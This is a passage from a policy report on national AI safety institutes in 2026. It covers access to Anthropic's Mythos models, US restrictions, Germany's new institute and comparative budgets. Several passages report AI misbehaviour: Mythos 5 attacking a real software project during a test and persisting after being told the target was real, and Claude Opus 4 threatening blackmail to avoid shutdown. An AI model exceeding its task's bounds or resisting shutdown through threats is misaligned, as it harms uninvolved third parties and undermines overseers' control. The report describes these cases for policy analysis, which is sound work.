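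Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had used Mythos through Project Glasswing (Fortune, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. Even parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5, though a source in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

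The department partially restored access to Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. The public regained access to Fable 5, but only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

There is no evidence that Britain or any other government with an institute fared better during those eighteen days than governments without one. The directive contained no exceptions for allies. It covered AISI's foreign staff, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has said publicly whether the testers lost access.

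Britain was in a better position both before and after the withdrawal. Its testers had already examined Fable's safeguards and kept what they had learned. AISI was also testing Mythos 5 in July, because that was the model in the incident where an agent attacked a real open-source project. ENISA was still waiting for the model then. It is unclear how AISI obtained it while only approved American organisations could use it. Anthropic or the US government may have treated testing differently from ordinary use.

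### Access narrows in September

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that the company had not given the model to AISI before release, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute at that stage. Comparable American organisations did get access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern in the British government. AISI later published a letter stating that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

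On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic had announced the first version. ENISA may use it only for defence and did not receive 5.1. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Access can therefore depend as much on the developer's willingness, and on what Washington allows, as on who is asking.

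On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official called this American policy for every new frontier model. The policy still allows British tests before release if the Americans finish early enough. This may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested shortly before it came out.

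In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. Narayan then said AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He added that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

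The table sets out the public record of access to each version.

| Body | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Before release, then a newer version | Testing it in July | Not before release; unclear since October |
| American agencies | Some early, others later | Parts of the NSA had it, then lost it in June | Comparable American organisations had it |
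| ENISA | None | From September, for defence only | None in September |
| German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies | None known | None known | None in September |

### Five capacities and their substitutes

States without an institute lacked five things that Britain had for most of the year. In each case they had a partial substitute.

| Capacity | Nearest substitute in 2026 | Main weakness of the substitute |
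|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access | ENISA's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to GPT-6 Astra and Mythos came after release |
| Staff who can judge a developer's claims | AISI's published results; university researchers | The results answer British questions; academics may not get the model |
| Test infrastructure | A secure EU testing platform | Not due until the end of 2026 |
| A seat in the international network | The EU's seat, for member states; the Five Eyes alliance, for New Zealand | No public sign that either passed on Mythos test results |
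| Early warning | Advice from national cybersecurity agencies | Usually general, and dependent on others' tests |

Pre-release access mattered most in April, when defenders had little time to prepare for models that could find software flaws quickly. EU members could also hope the Commission would compel access under the AI Act, but its enforcement powers began only in August. There is little evidence for TNW's view that ENISA's access is an early example of the Act at work. Anthropic made its offer in May, before those powers began, and the Commission has not said whether legal pressure hastened the agreement.

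The dispute over Fable 5 shows why a government needs its own technical staff. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any trick, while the American government thought the matter serious enough to stop the model. Judging between them would have required trying the technique on both models, which outsiders could not do once Anthropic had switched Fable off. Only people who had tested it earlier had their own results to use. A ministry could hire university researchers to run such tests, but it would have to find them, clear them and agree terms with the developer before the next dispute.

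The EU's AI Office could not readily replace national staff. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to TNW. Even if all of them were engineers, which is very unlikely, the British institute would still have far more technical staff. A team of 36 could still test one model well if it did little else.

Testing a model requires a secure place to run it and a set of tests that measure something useful. The need for a secure place was part of the reason ENISA spent the summer waiting. The Commission is building a secure platform with its Joint Research Centre and ENISA, and a small state could probably use it more cheaply than it could build its own. Developing useful tests takes longer. AISI had been making its tests harder for three years, but in May 2026 it still needed new simulated networks with active defences because the best models could complete nearly all the old tasks. A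 new institute could borrow AISI's published methods and open-source software but would soon have to write its own tests.

It is hard to show that membership in the international network made a difference in this episode. Members run joint tests and may exchange findings privately, but the only ones publicly known to have tested Mythos are Britain, the United States and, from September, the EU through ENISA. Pralle and colleagues point out that Germany, which had not yet built its institute, depended on what its partners chose to share. Members without access to Mythos may have depended on Britain and the United States nearly as much. Members did gain a regular contact at AISI whom they could ask for details missing from the public posts.

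AISI could warn British ministers about what a model could do, sometimes months before the public found out. But there is no sign that it warned them of the American decision in June, which Anthropic learned of only hours before the models became unavailable. A state worried about losing access to American models would have learned more from its embassy in Washington than from a testing laboratory.

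### How much the British access was worth

Events in the autumn showed how easily Britain's voluntary access could lapse. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, argued that the institute lacked enforcement powers and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Both made these comments, reported by TNW, before the White House reversed its position in October. The reversal weakens McBride's prediction a little, but it also shows that Britain's access depends on the White House.

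AISI's loss of access also hurt governments that relied on its published results, because it had none to publish on Mythos 5.1. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, countries that depend on others' tests cannot simply switch to American ones.

The published results were good enough to guide basic security. AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access control, and thorough logging, which a hospital in Norway or Austria could adopt even if no one in its country had access to Mythos. The results were less useful for questions specific to one country, such as whether the newest model could attack a particular type of railway signal.

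AISI also had no power to act on what it found. Its testers' progress against Fable's safeguards did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model. The American government halted the release three days later using export law, and no public evidence connects that decision to the British work. Among the governments without an institute, EU members had the better legal position from August, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe. A state that wanted both to test models and to restrict their sale would need its own evaluators, the Commission's powers, and a way to share findings between the two.

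The strongest argument for leaving such tests to others is the danger of running them, as in the July incident that AISI disclosed in August. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes the reviews of the incident that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. It targeted a real software project only after its first attempts failed, and in later tests it continued even after the testers told it that the target was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

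Anthropic then replayed the session from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses for its public models, so the figures do not describe what ordinary customers would experience. They are still useful to any government that plans to give AI agents access to its networks, and such a government could read them without having taken the risk itself. Part of that risk fell on the maintainer of the software project, who had not agreed to any of this.

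## Germany: from relying on existing agencies to founding an institute

Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to found an AI Safety and Security Institute until 8 June 2026. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August. As far as public reporting shows, in December 2026 it still consisted of staff from two existing agencies and had no published budget.

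### Two years with the cybersecurity office

Until June 2026, Germany relied mainly on its cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), for AI safety work. The BSI issues warnings, minimum standards and recommendations (Zinn, *Germany is reinforcing its digital defences*, 2026). According to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), the BSI also led the government's efforts on AI security and took part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December 2025.

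The BSI's knowledge of the most advanced models was largely secondhand. It was in contact with Anthropic about Claude Mythos but had not tested the model itself by late October 2026, according to the government's answers to parliamentary questions, reported in mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. It could still draw general conclusions, for example that attackers would exploit known flaws faster, leaving operators less time to fix them.

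The German government never published a refusal to found an institute. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Bundesregierung, 2025) came closest to explaining why it had not founded one. The document is the government's written answer of July 2025 to questions from the far-right AfD, which had asked about tests in which an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The government replied that it had no further information on the tests. It relied on sources such as the International AI Safety Report, which summarises published research, for its general picture of the risks.

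The government mainly argued that the EU was already dealing with the matter. The AI Office supervised general-purpose models, watched for unforeseen risks and reported on them to the member states, so the government planned no national rules for models. That is a reason not to write a German law, but not a reason against a body that tests models without regulating anyone, which Germany later decided to found. When the AfD asked about a central body to test AI systems that can modify themselves, the government pointed to a draft law naming the market surveillance authorities, whose job is to supervise products.

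The government also read the Seoul commitment broadly, writing that the planned network could include research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as safety institutes. The Seoul text allows this reading, and Germany had research to contribute. It had spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethical AI, besides €50 million a year for five university AI centres that do some of the same work. But as in Sweden, university projects did not give ministers a team they could ask about a particular model.

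### The campaign of 2025

Pressure for an institute began before that answer. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) of the think tank KIRA called on the incoming government in March 2025 to found one. They complained that nothing had happened since Seoul, and that Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network.

Fox and Leicht argued that the AI Office has no mandate for national security. Their other arguments concerned Germany's allies. A report from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, had proposed an American-led AI coalition of the Five Eyes countries, which would exclude Germany. Fox and Leicht doubted that the American and British governments would always share their institutes' findings, especially those that affected their own national interests. A foreign institute would also want to know that someone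 in Berlin could understand the information and act on it.

They proposed a small remit: spotting new developments early, advising the government on AI and national security, and researching AI-enabled threats. An open letter from German AI researchers, published at about the same time, also called for an institute and complained that Germany had no coordinated approach while other countries were founding a second wave of institutes. In October 2025 another group of researchers proposed an institute with a broader remit, according to Pralle and colleagues.

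The campaign had little visible effect that year. Four months after the KIRA article, the government was still pointing to the EU. But the campaigners had designed an institute before ministers wanted one, and parts of their design reappeared in 2026, including the rule that the institute should not regulate.

### Mythos and the decision of June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the German government at first had no access to it. Wählisch writes that the idea of an institute gained wider attention in Germany during a public debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

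Industry associations took the opportunity to lobby. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter dated 7 May, cited the British institute's tests as proof that AI models could now carry out complex attacks on company networks on their own. On the same day the KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, sent its demand for a national institute to members of parliament, the Chancellery and nine ministries. Its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), shows that it also wanted German and European AI tools for detecting and repelling attacks, which some of its members might hope to sell.

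The British results strengthened the case for Germany running its own tests, because lobbyists in Berlin presented them as evidence of what Germany could not find out for itself. Any German ministry could read the results for free, which is the usual argument for leaving the tests to others.

The National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, made the decision on 8 June. The government had created the council only in 2025 to coordinate its response to threats across ministries. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the next day that the institute would follow the British model and bring together world-leading experts to quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government.

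Ministers themselves therefore named Mythos as an example of what they wanted tested. They also cited cyber-attacks, and the council's decision seems to have dealt mainly with what advanced models mean for German cybersecurity. A second reason became prominent in August, after the summer's incidents. According to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), the digital ministry pointed to recent publications on AI safety incidents and to increasingly concrete risks of losing control over very capable models. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, stressed that AI had to stay controllable.

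In statements reported in the press, ministers mentioned neither the researchers' campaign nor the debate about banks. Pralle and colleagues write that the decision implements the Seoul commitment, but that commitment was two years old and cannot explain the timing. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos is a better explanation, since the council acted two months later.

The American order that shut down Anthropic's newest models may have strengthened the government's resolve, but it came four days after the council's decision and so cannot have caused it. Asked about the order on 16 June, Dobrindt said Germany had to catch up in the AI race, or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (DPA's *Minister* (2026)).

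### A virtual start in Berlin

dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that the institute opened on 31 August without a photo call or ceremony. The government calls the first phase a "virtual" core because the institute has no separate organisation yet and two existing agencies supply its staff. The BSI covers security and the Federal Network Agency covers safety. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for the institute.

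The institute's tasks are to test capable models, analyse their effects on security, advise the government and build up German expertise. It is explicitly not a regulator. invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), which draws on government information, calls it a "think and do tank". By then its staff were already in contact with counterparts in France, Britain and the AI Office. Joint statements with the French and British governments suggest that Germany intends to join the international network.

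The BSI was an obvious choice. The Federal Network Agency was less obvious, because it mainly regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, which have little to do with losing control of an AI system. It was most likely chosen for its new role in enforcing the AI Act.

Berlin is the institute's seat only for this first phase. Several places had campaigned to host the institute, including Munich, Darmstadt and above all Saarbrücken, which has a university and several research institutes for AI and cybersecurity. The Saarland's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered to cover the rent for a time. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the long term too, since staff will often have to brief ministries at short notice and discuss classified material. They compare the institute with the foreign intelligence service, which moved its headquarters from Pullach in Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons.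 The Saarland's economy minister has said the state will try again in the second phase. Spain put its agency, AESIA, in A Coruña for reasons of regional policy, and similar considerations could still move the German institute.

### Budget and staff by December 2026

Fox and Leicht suggested an annual budget of about €60 million, in line with Britain. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the main association of the German digital industry, proposed at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. Bitkom wanted the government to release the money in stages as the institute hired top specialists.

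The government has not said what it will spend. As of early September, the two ministries had not answered a press inquiry about staffing and funding. On 27 October the Bundestag's news service reported that the government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and would build it up step by step (*Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI*, 2026).

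The draft budget for 2027 gives little information about the institute's funding. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, published by the news site Netzpolitik in November, found that only three of more than eighty lines in the digital ministry's section were clearly about AI. Money for the institute could be in one of the others. The ministry announced €80 million to promote AI applications in business and public administration, slightly more than Bitkom wanted for the institute in a normal year. The government also planned to spend up to €250 million on a framework contract for AI platform services.

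According to Bitkom, the British team recruited leading researchers and people from AI companies in its first eleven weeks. The German government could not say how many staff it wanted twenty weeks after the council's decision.

On 13 November parliament debated a motion from the Greens, who want the government to turn the institute into a powerful, independent testing body and to give the BSI more staff, money and equipment. Parliament referred the motion to committee, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). It will probably fail because the Greens are in opposition.

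### A dedicated institute or the old arrangement renamed?

A dedicated institute needs a mandate, its own staff and a budget. The German institute has a mandate, although the government has not settled its limits. As far as the public record shows, it has no staff of its own, since its people work for the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, and it has no known budget. On a strict reading, Germany had founded an institute by December 2026, but it was not yet a dedicated one.

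The German institute is similar to France's INESIA, which also borrows its staff, but INESIA can draw on a laboratory with long experience of testing AI systems. Neither German agency is known to have tested a frontier model, so the German institute starts with less testing experience.

The institute is still more than the old arrangement under a new name. Before June 2026, AI safety work was mostly a cybersecurity matter, and no German body had the job of studying whether people could lose control of a model. Two agencies now have that job, and foreign institutes have a named partner in Berlin. The government has also committed to a second phase with more subjects and more capacity.

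How much these changes matter depends on the second phase. A virtual core can be a sensible way to begin, and the British institute also grew out of a small taskforce. But that taskforce recruited outside experts from the start, while the German core has reassigned existing officials. If the government stays in the first phase for several years, the BSI will do much the same work as before, with a second agency working alongside it.

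Bitkom (2026) said on 9 June that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. This was nearly true for France, but the British institute employs more than 250 people by Bitkom's own count.

### An evaluator inside two enforcement agencies

The most serious objection to the first phase is about access to unreleased models, which developers grant voluntarily.

Pralle and colleagues argue that developers may share less with this institute because its staff work at the Federal Network Agency and the BSI. The Federal Network Agency can ask the Commission to act against developers, and the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security. If a developer told the institute that an unreleased model sometimes ignores its safeguards, the developer's lawyers would have to consider whether that admission could reach agency staff preparing a complaint to the Commission.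 They could not check, so the safest course would be to say less.

Information shared in confidence could lead to a penalty in fewer circumstances than this suggests, because the agency may legally turn to the Commission only when its own supervision of AI products requires it. A cautious lawyer might still worry, particularly while the institute's scope is unsettled. Pralle and colleagues add that developers need to know whether the institute will remain a scientific partner or may later take on regulatory work.

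The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, has given developers another reason for caution. In October she told *Der Spiegel* that the leading American and Chinese AI companies paid far too little attention to security. She called for rules that go beyond voluntary commitments and for a body to check compliance, and she warned that companies might face liability questions (Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*). This was a reasonable view after a summer of runaway agents, and she did not ask for the BSI or the institute to become that body. But her agency supplies half of a team that has to win those companies' trust, and the BSI has described the institute as non-regulatory.

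So far there is little evidence on whether the institute's parent agencies make developers less willing to cooperate. No developer is publicly known to have refused the institute anything because of them. In August OpenAI registered as lobbying for a German institute and offered to share its experience from abroad (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)). That commits a company to very little, and an adviser without powers may suit it better than another regulator. The BSI had not tested Mythos, but its enforcement powers were probably not the reason, since no EU body is known to have had any version of the model before September. The British institute regulates nobody and still did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, so a lack of regulatory powers does not guarantee access.

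The objection is plausible, but enforcement is only one of several influences on access, and the quality of the staff and US government policy may matter more. Even so, the German government can decide where the institute sits, while it can do nothing about US policy.

As a remedy, Pralle and colleagues suggest passing only general findings to the two agencies. This is difficult to guarantee in the first phase because the testers and the enforcers have the same employers.

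It also has a drawback. Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action after the institute finds a serious threat, and when it would have to involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office. If testers discovered that an unreleased model could take over a type of controller used in German waterworks, a general finding that did not name the developer would be enough for the BSI to warn the waterworks, but the Commission could not act against the developer without knowing which one it was. The government could agree with developers in advance on an exception for imminent danger, but it has not said publicly how it would handle such a case.

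A different answer is to make testing compulsory, so that access no longer depends on trust. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, proposed this in early November together with its AI laboratory. Independent testers would examine frontier models from development onwards and before they reach the market, with access to the models and information about their training. The institute would help secure that access and prepare the results for the government, while approved inspection organisations could carry out the tests, which would give the TÜV companies a new line of business. The proposal would need European legislation unless the government abandoned its 2025 position that Germany should not add its own rules for models.

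### The case for a federally owned company

Under most proposals in the German debate, the institute would leave its parent agencies and become a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. The precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has the same legal form. Fox and Leicht suggested this model in 2025, Bitkom repeated the suggestion in June 2026, and Pralle and colleagues worked it out in detail.

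SPRIND's main attraction is its flexibility on pay. Federally funded bodies in Germany may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, but SPRIND's law, passed in 2023, lets the company make exceptions for compelling reasons so that it can conclude contracts quickly in competitive fields. The law also allows SPRIND to carry over 30 per cent of its yearly federal funding and use it for other approved purposes, which would help an institute whose priorities can change within weeks when a new model appears.

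Pralle and colleagues themselves point out that these freedoms do not come with the legal form, so Parliament would have to grant them by law. Bitkom thinks the cabinet could found the company quickly, with a law to follow that covers pay and, later, access to classified material. The company would therefore be weakest at the start, when it most needed good recruits. It might also have to wait for access to classified material that the BSI can already handle.

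A German institute would not strictly need to be a company to offer high salaries. The British institute does so from inside a government department because it is exempt from ordinary pay rules. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a German public body could obtain the same freedoms.

A company would do more to solve the access problem, because its staff would no longer work for an enforcement agency. But it would not be independent of the government, which as the only shareholder would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Bitkom wants the digital ministry to take the lead, and that ministry also represents the government on the AI Act. A suspicious developer would therefore still have some reason to worry, though less than now.

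The government told parliament in July 2026 that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal form. It had not publicly settled the question by early December.

### A narrow security mandate or a broad social one

The dispute about the institute's subjects is often presented as a choice between two positions, but there are at least four on record.

| Who | What the institute should cover |
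|---|---|
| National Security Council, June 2026 | Mainly the effects of advanced models on German cybersecurity |
| Bitkom | Offensive cyber skills, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation |
| Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | Also privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement |
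| Government's announcement of 31 August | Risks and opportunities of advanced models, and Germany's resilience, with findings for business and civil society |

Bitkom's "narrow" mandate is therefore wider than the one the council seems to have decided on. Bitkom would leave out labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because other bodies already deal with them. It argues that keeping to a narrow mission protects an institute from political capture and preserves the technical reputation that persuades developers to hand over unreleased models. Bitkom also has an interest in excluding these subjects, because they are the ones most likely to trouble its more than 2,300 members, which include nearly all the big international technology companies and many firms that use AI on their own employees and customers.

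The DFKI researchers have the stronger case if the question is how many people AI affects today. A biased recruitment tool harms applicants now, while a model's help with a biological weapon may never lead to an attack. But the AI Act already gives supervisors authority over recruitment tools, and no German body had a comparable duty for dangerous abilities in frontier models before 2026. Studying hospitals and job centres requires different staff from breaking a model's safeguards, and an institute without a known budget could not hire both.

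Bitkom's plan would still leave nobody in particular to study what happens when thousands of employers adopt similar models at once, because supervisors look at individual products. A research institute might be better suited to this than a testing team, since the work requires labour market data and little or no access to unreleased models.

The government is broadening the institute's remit in a different direction from the one the DFKI researchers want. Adding AI's opportunities to the remit could draw the institute into promoting AI. Wählisch warns that without stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, the institute could become an extension of industrial policy, and he points to the American institute's change of mission. Bitkom, although it cares about German competitiveness, wants other parts of government to handle that issue.

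## How far budgets, EU law, industrial policy and doubts about risk explain the choices

In July 2025 the German government pointed to the EU when members of parliament asked who would deal with advanced AI models. Eleven months later it decided to found an institute. Germany's economy had barely changed, and the EU's AI Office had lost none of its powers. A country's size or EU membership therefore can't explain the timing, although either may have made it easier for some governments to wait.

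The usual explanations for the lack of an institute are cost, the EU's responsibility for frontier models, industrial priorities, doubt about catastrophic risk, and resistance from existing agencies. The table applies them to six states that had no institute in December 2026, and to Australia and Germany before they changed course.

Almost no government explained why it lacks an institute, so "stated" here means only that ministers or official documents gave the explanation for how they handle AI risk in general. "Argued" means that someone other than ministers made the case. "Unsupported" means that the public record contains neither kind of support, though the explanation could still be true.

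| State | Cost | EU competence | Industrial priorities | Doubt about catastrophic risk | Resistance from existing agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Argued | Unsupported | Stated | Unsupported | Argued |
| Netherlands | Unsupported | Stated | Unsupported | Stated | Unsupported |
| Italy | Stated | Stated | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Spain | Unsupported | Stated | Stated | Unsupported | Unsupported |
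| Switzerland | Unsupported | Does not apply | Stated | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| New Zealand | Unsupported | Does not apply | Stated | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Australia, to November 2025 | Unsupported | Does not apply | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Germany, to June 2026 | Unsupported | Stated | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Of the 37 cells that apply, 25 are unsupported. Australia's row has no support because its ministers explained why they wanted an institute, but not why they had waited. Some of the "stated" cells are also weak. For example, Italy's parliament told its agencies to supervise AI without new money, but this rule did not block any proposed testing institute.

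### What an equal effort would cost

The British AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* says the institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, which would be £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. The comparison below leaves out the extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October 2026, because the period it covers is unknown.

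Australia's A$29.9 million averages about A$7.5 million a year over four years. This is a fairer figure than the total, which the Australian blog hey.paris compares with Britain's initial investment of £100 million.

Britain's GDP was about $3.6 trillion in 2024, so £66 million is £18.3 million per trillion dollars of GDP. Sweden's GDP was about $0.6 trillion, so spending the same share of GDP would cost it £11 million, or roughly SEK 143 million, a year. For New Zealand, with a GDP of about $0.26 trillion, the equivalent is £4.8 million, or roughly NZ$11 million.

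The table applies this method to the other states. The GDP figures and exchange rates are rounded (£1 is worth $1.30, €1.15, A$2, SEK 13 or NZ$2.25), so the results are approximate.

| State | Yearly sum for an institute | In pounds | Cost of matching Britain's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million | £66 million | £66 million |
| United States | About $10 million | £8 million | £530 million |
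| Germany (proposals) | €60 million to €75 million | £52 million to £65 million | £86 million |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | £3.7 million | £33 million |
| Sweden (proposal) | SEK 30 million | £2.3 million | £11 million |
| New Zealand | None | None | £4.8 million |

The American economy is eight times as large as Britain's, but the American testing body has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so governments evidently don't set these budgets in proportion to GDP. Australia spends about a ninth of what it would need to match Britain's spending as a share of GDP, and the Swedish commission asked for about a fifth of what Sweden would need. The commission also proposed a research fund of SEK 50 million, which would bring Sweden to more than half of that amount if it were renewed every year, but the commission did not say whether it would be.

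Sweden could have afforded either the commission's institute or one on Britain's scale. In October 2025 the finance ministry presented an AI and data package worth about SEK 500 million a year until 2030, including the AI workshop, the AI factory, a sandbox and AI for healthcare (Finansdepartementet, 2025). The commission's institute would have cost 6 per cent of that, and one on Britain's scale 29 per cent.

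The government has not published a separate total for AI computing, but according to RISE, the commission's requests included one-off investments of SEK 300 million for training models and SEK 200 million for running AI services, plus SEK 25 million a year for each to keep the equipment up to date. The yearly upgrades alone would have cost more than running the institute.

New Zealand's spending on AI computing is harder to establish. The nearest comparison is its AI research platform, whose budget of NZ$10 million a year would almost pay for a proportional institute. The platform funds research, not computing hardware, but the government was willing to spend this much on AI.

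### Why a minimum size may matter more

Testing a frontier model is as hard in New Zealand as in the United Kingdom. An institute that covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, safeguards and the model's own behaviour needs specialists in each area, and enough of them to continue the work if one resigns.

Suppose a small institute has four teams of five and another five people for engineering and management. If all 25 earned £145,000, the top of the British institute's ordinary pay scale, salaries alone would cost £3.6 million a year. That is more than the Swedish commission wanted for its whole institute, and three-quarters of what New Zealand would spend if it matched Britain's budget relative to the size of its economy. As a share of the economy, the same 25 people would cost New Zealand fourteen times as much as they would cost Britain.

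Paying less would be risky because AI safety and alignment specialists can work abroad. Their pay has risen 45 per cent since 2023, according to a report by the payroll company Rise cited by Pralle and colleagues. Still, according to the Swedish commission's *Roadmap for Sweden*, a research programme financed by the Wallenberg foundations had brought 67 leading international researchers to Swedish universities by 2024. That programme had SEK 6.5 billion to spend until 2031, and the institute's budget would have been a tiny fraction of that.

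Computing power is another fixed cost, and the British institute's own budget does not cover it. That institute can use £1.5 billion worth of public machines, and the proportional equivalent for Sweden would be £250 million. Testing a model through the developer's interface takes much less computing than training or altering models for research, so a small state could begin with that cheaper work.

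*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve African evaluation projects, similarly concludes that a standing institution needs its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. All twelve projects depended on grants or credits that would run out. Some produced high-quality tests, but project money did not pay anyone to follow a model through its updates or to build expertise over time. This is a reason to doubt RISE's alternative to a Swedish institute, a research programme, unless it also paid for a permanent team.

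The same study gives reason to doubt that cost explains these choices. It finds that Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, although there is no public record of dedicated computing power. Kenya's economy is about half the size of New Zealand's. Singapore, whose economy is slightly smaller than Sweden's, also has an institute.

Small institutes can exist, but they may have to choose their subjects. hey.paris makes this point about Australia, which has no frontier developer and would often be testing models after their worldwide release. It suggests that Australia specialise in a niche, such as how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and Australian rules. This would be cheaper than testing for every danger and would fill a gap that foreign institutes are unlikely to fill. However, it would not give Australia its own assessment of how well a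 new model can attack a computer network, the question that occupied Europe after Mythos.

### What EU law explains

Twelve of the high-income democracies in this comparison are EU members, namely the ten in the first section's table plus France and Germany. Of these, only France and Germany have founded anything like an institute, and both borrowed its staff from other bodies. Of the ten countries outside the EU, six have an institute (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States), while New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Taiwan do not. EU membership could well have made governments less inclined to set up their own institutes.

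EU law still allows member states to test models for their own purposes. The German, Dutch and Italian governments left the rules for general-purpose models to Brussels, but that did not settle whether anyone in their own countries should be able to examine one.

The AI Office has no national security mandate, which is a good reason to have a national institute. But this applies to all 27 members, so it can't explain why only two acted. In Germany, the announcement of Mythos seems to have prompted the decision.

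France acted earlier, around the time it hosted the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit probably helped, since all four countries that had hosted a summit had a testing body by the end of 2026. If hosting encourages governments to found testing bodies, Switzerland, the next host, may found one too.

France and Germany also chose a form that cost little at first. Neither had to recruit a team before announcing an institute, and existing agencies took on the new work rather than facing a new competitor. Italy could have done the same with ACN and a university laboratory. The difference therefore has more to do with what ministers wanted than with what EU law or the budget allowed.

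Switzerland and New Zealand show that a state can go without an institute for reasons unrelated to the EU. New Zealand could rely on its allies, much as EU member states relied on the AI Office. Switzerland had neither allies nor the AI Office to rely on, so its choice is the hardest to explain by saying that others were doing the work.

### Industrial priorities

Every government in this comparison wants more AI in its economy, including Britain's. British ministers set aside £2 billion for their AI Opportunities Action Plan, of which £240 million, about 12 per cent, was for the country's institute. The same share of Sweden's package would be SEK 60 million a year, twice what the commission wanted for running its institute.

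British ministers also present the institute as economic policy. In October 2026 HM Treasury wrote that the economic opportunities of AI depended on infrastructure, public services and businesses being resilient to new threats, and that its security package would give investors confidence. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the industry association techUK, welcomed the extra £120 million, which techUK had requested in its own budget submission, and called the institute a source of technical expertise and influence for Britain. In Germany, Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband lobbied for an institute too.

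Industrial priorities can therefore favour an institute or work against it. They work against it if ministers see it as the first step towards regulation. Rösti's wish not to stifle innovation and New Zealand's "light-touch" policy suggest this concern, although both referred to rules, not testing. Industrial priorities also work against an institute if it competes for money with something that promises growth sooner, as the Swedish finance ministry's slides suggest. The slides listed the AI Commission among the government's achievements on AI, next to funding for computing, healthcare and digitised archives, but left out the commission's institute.

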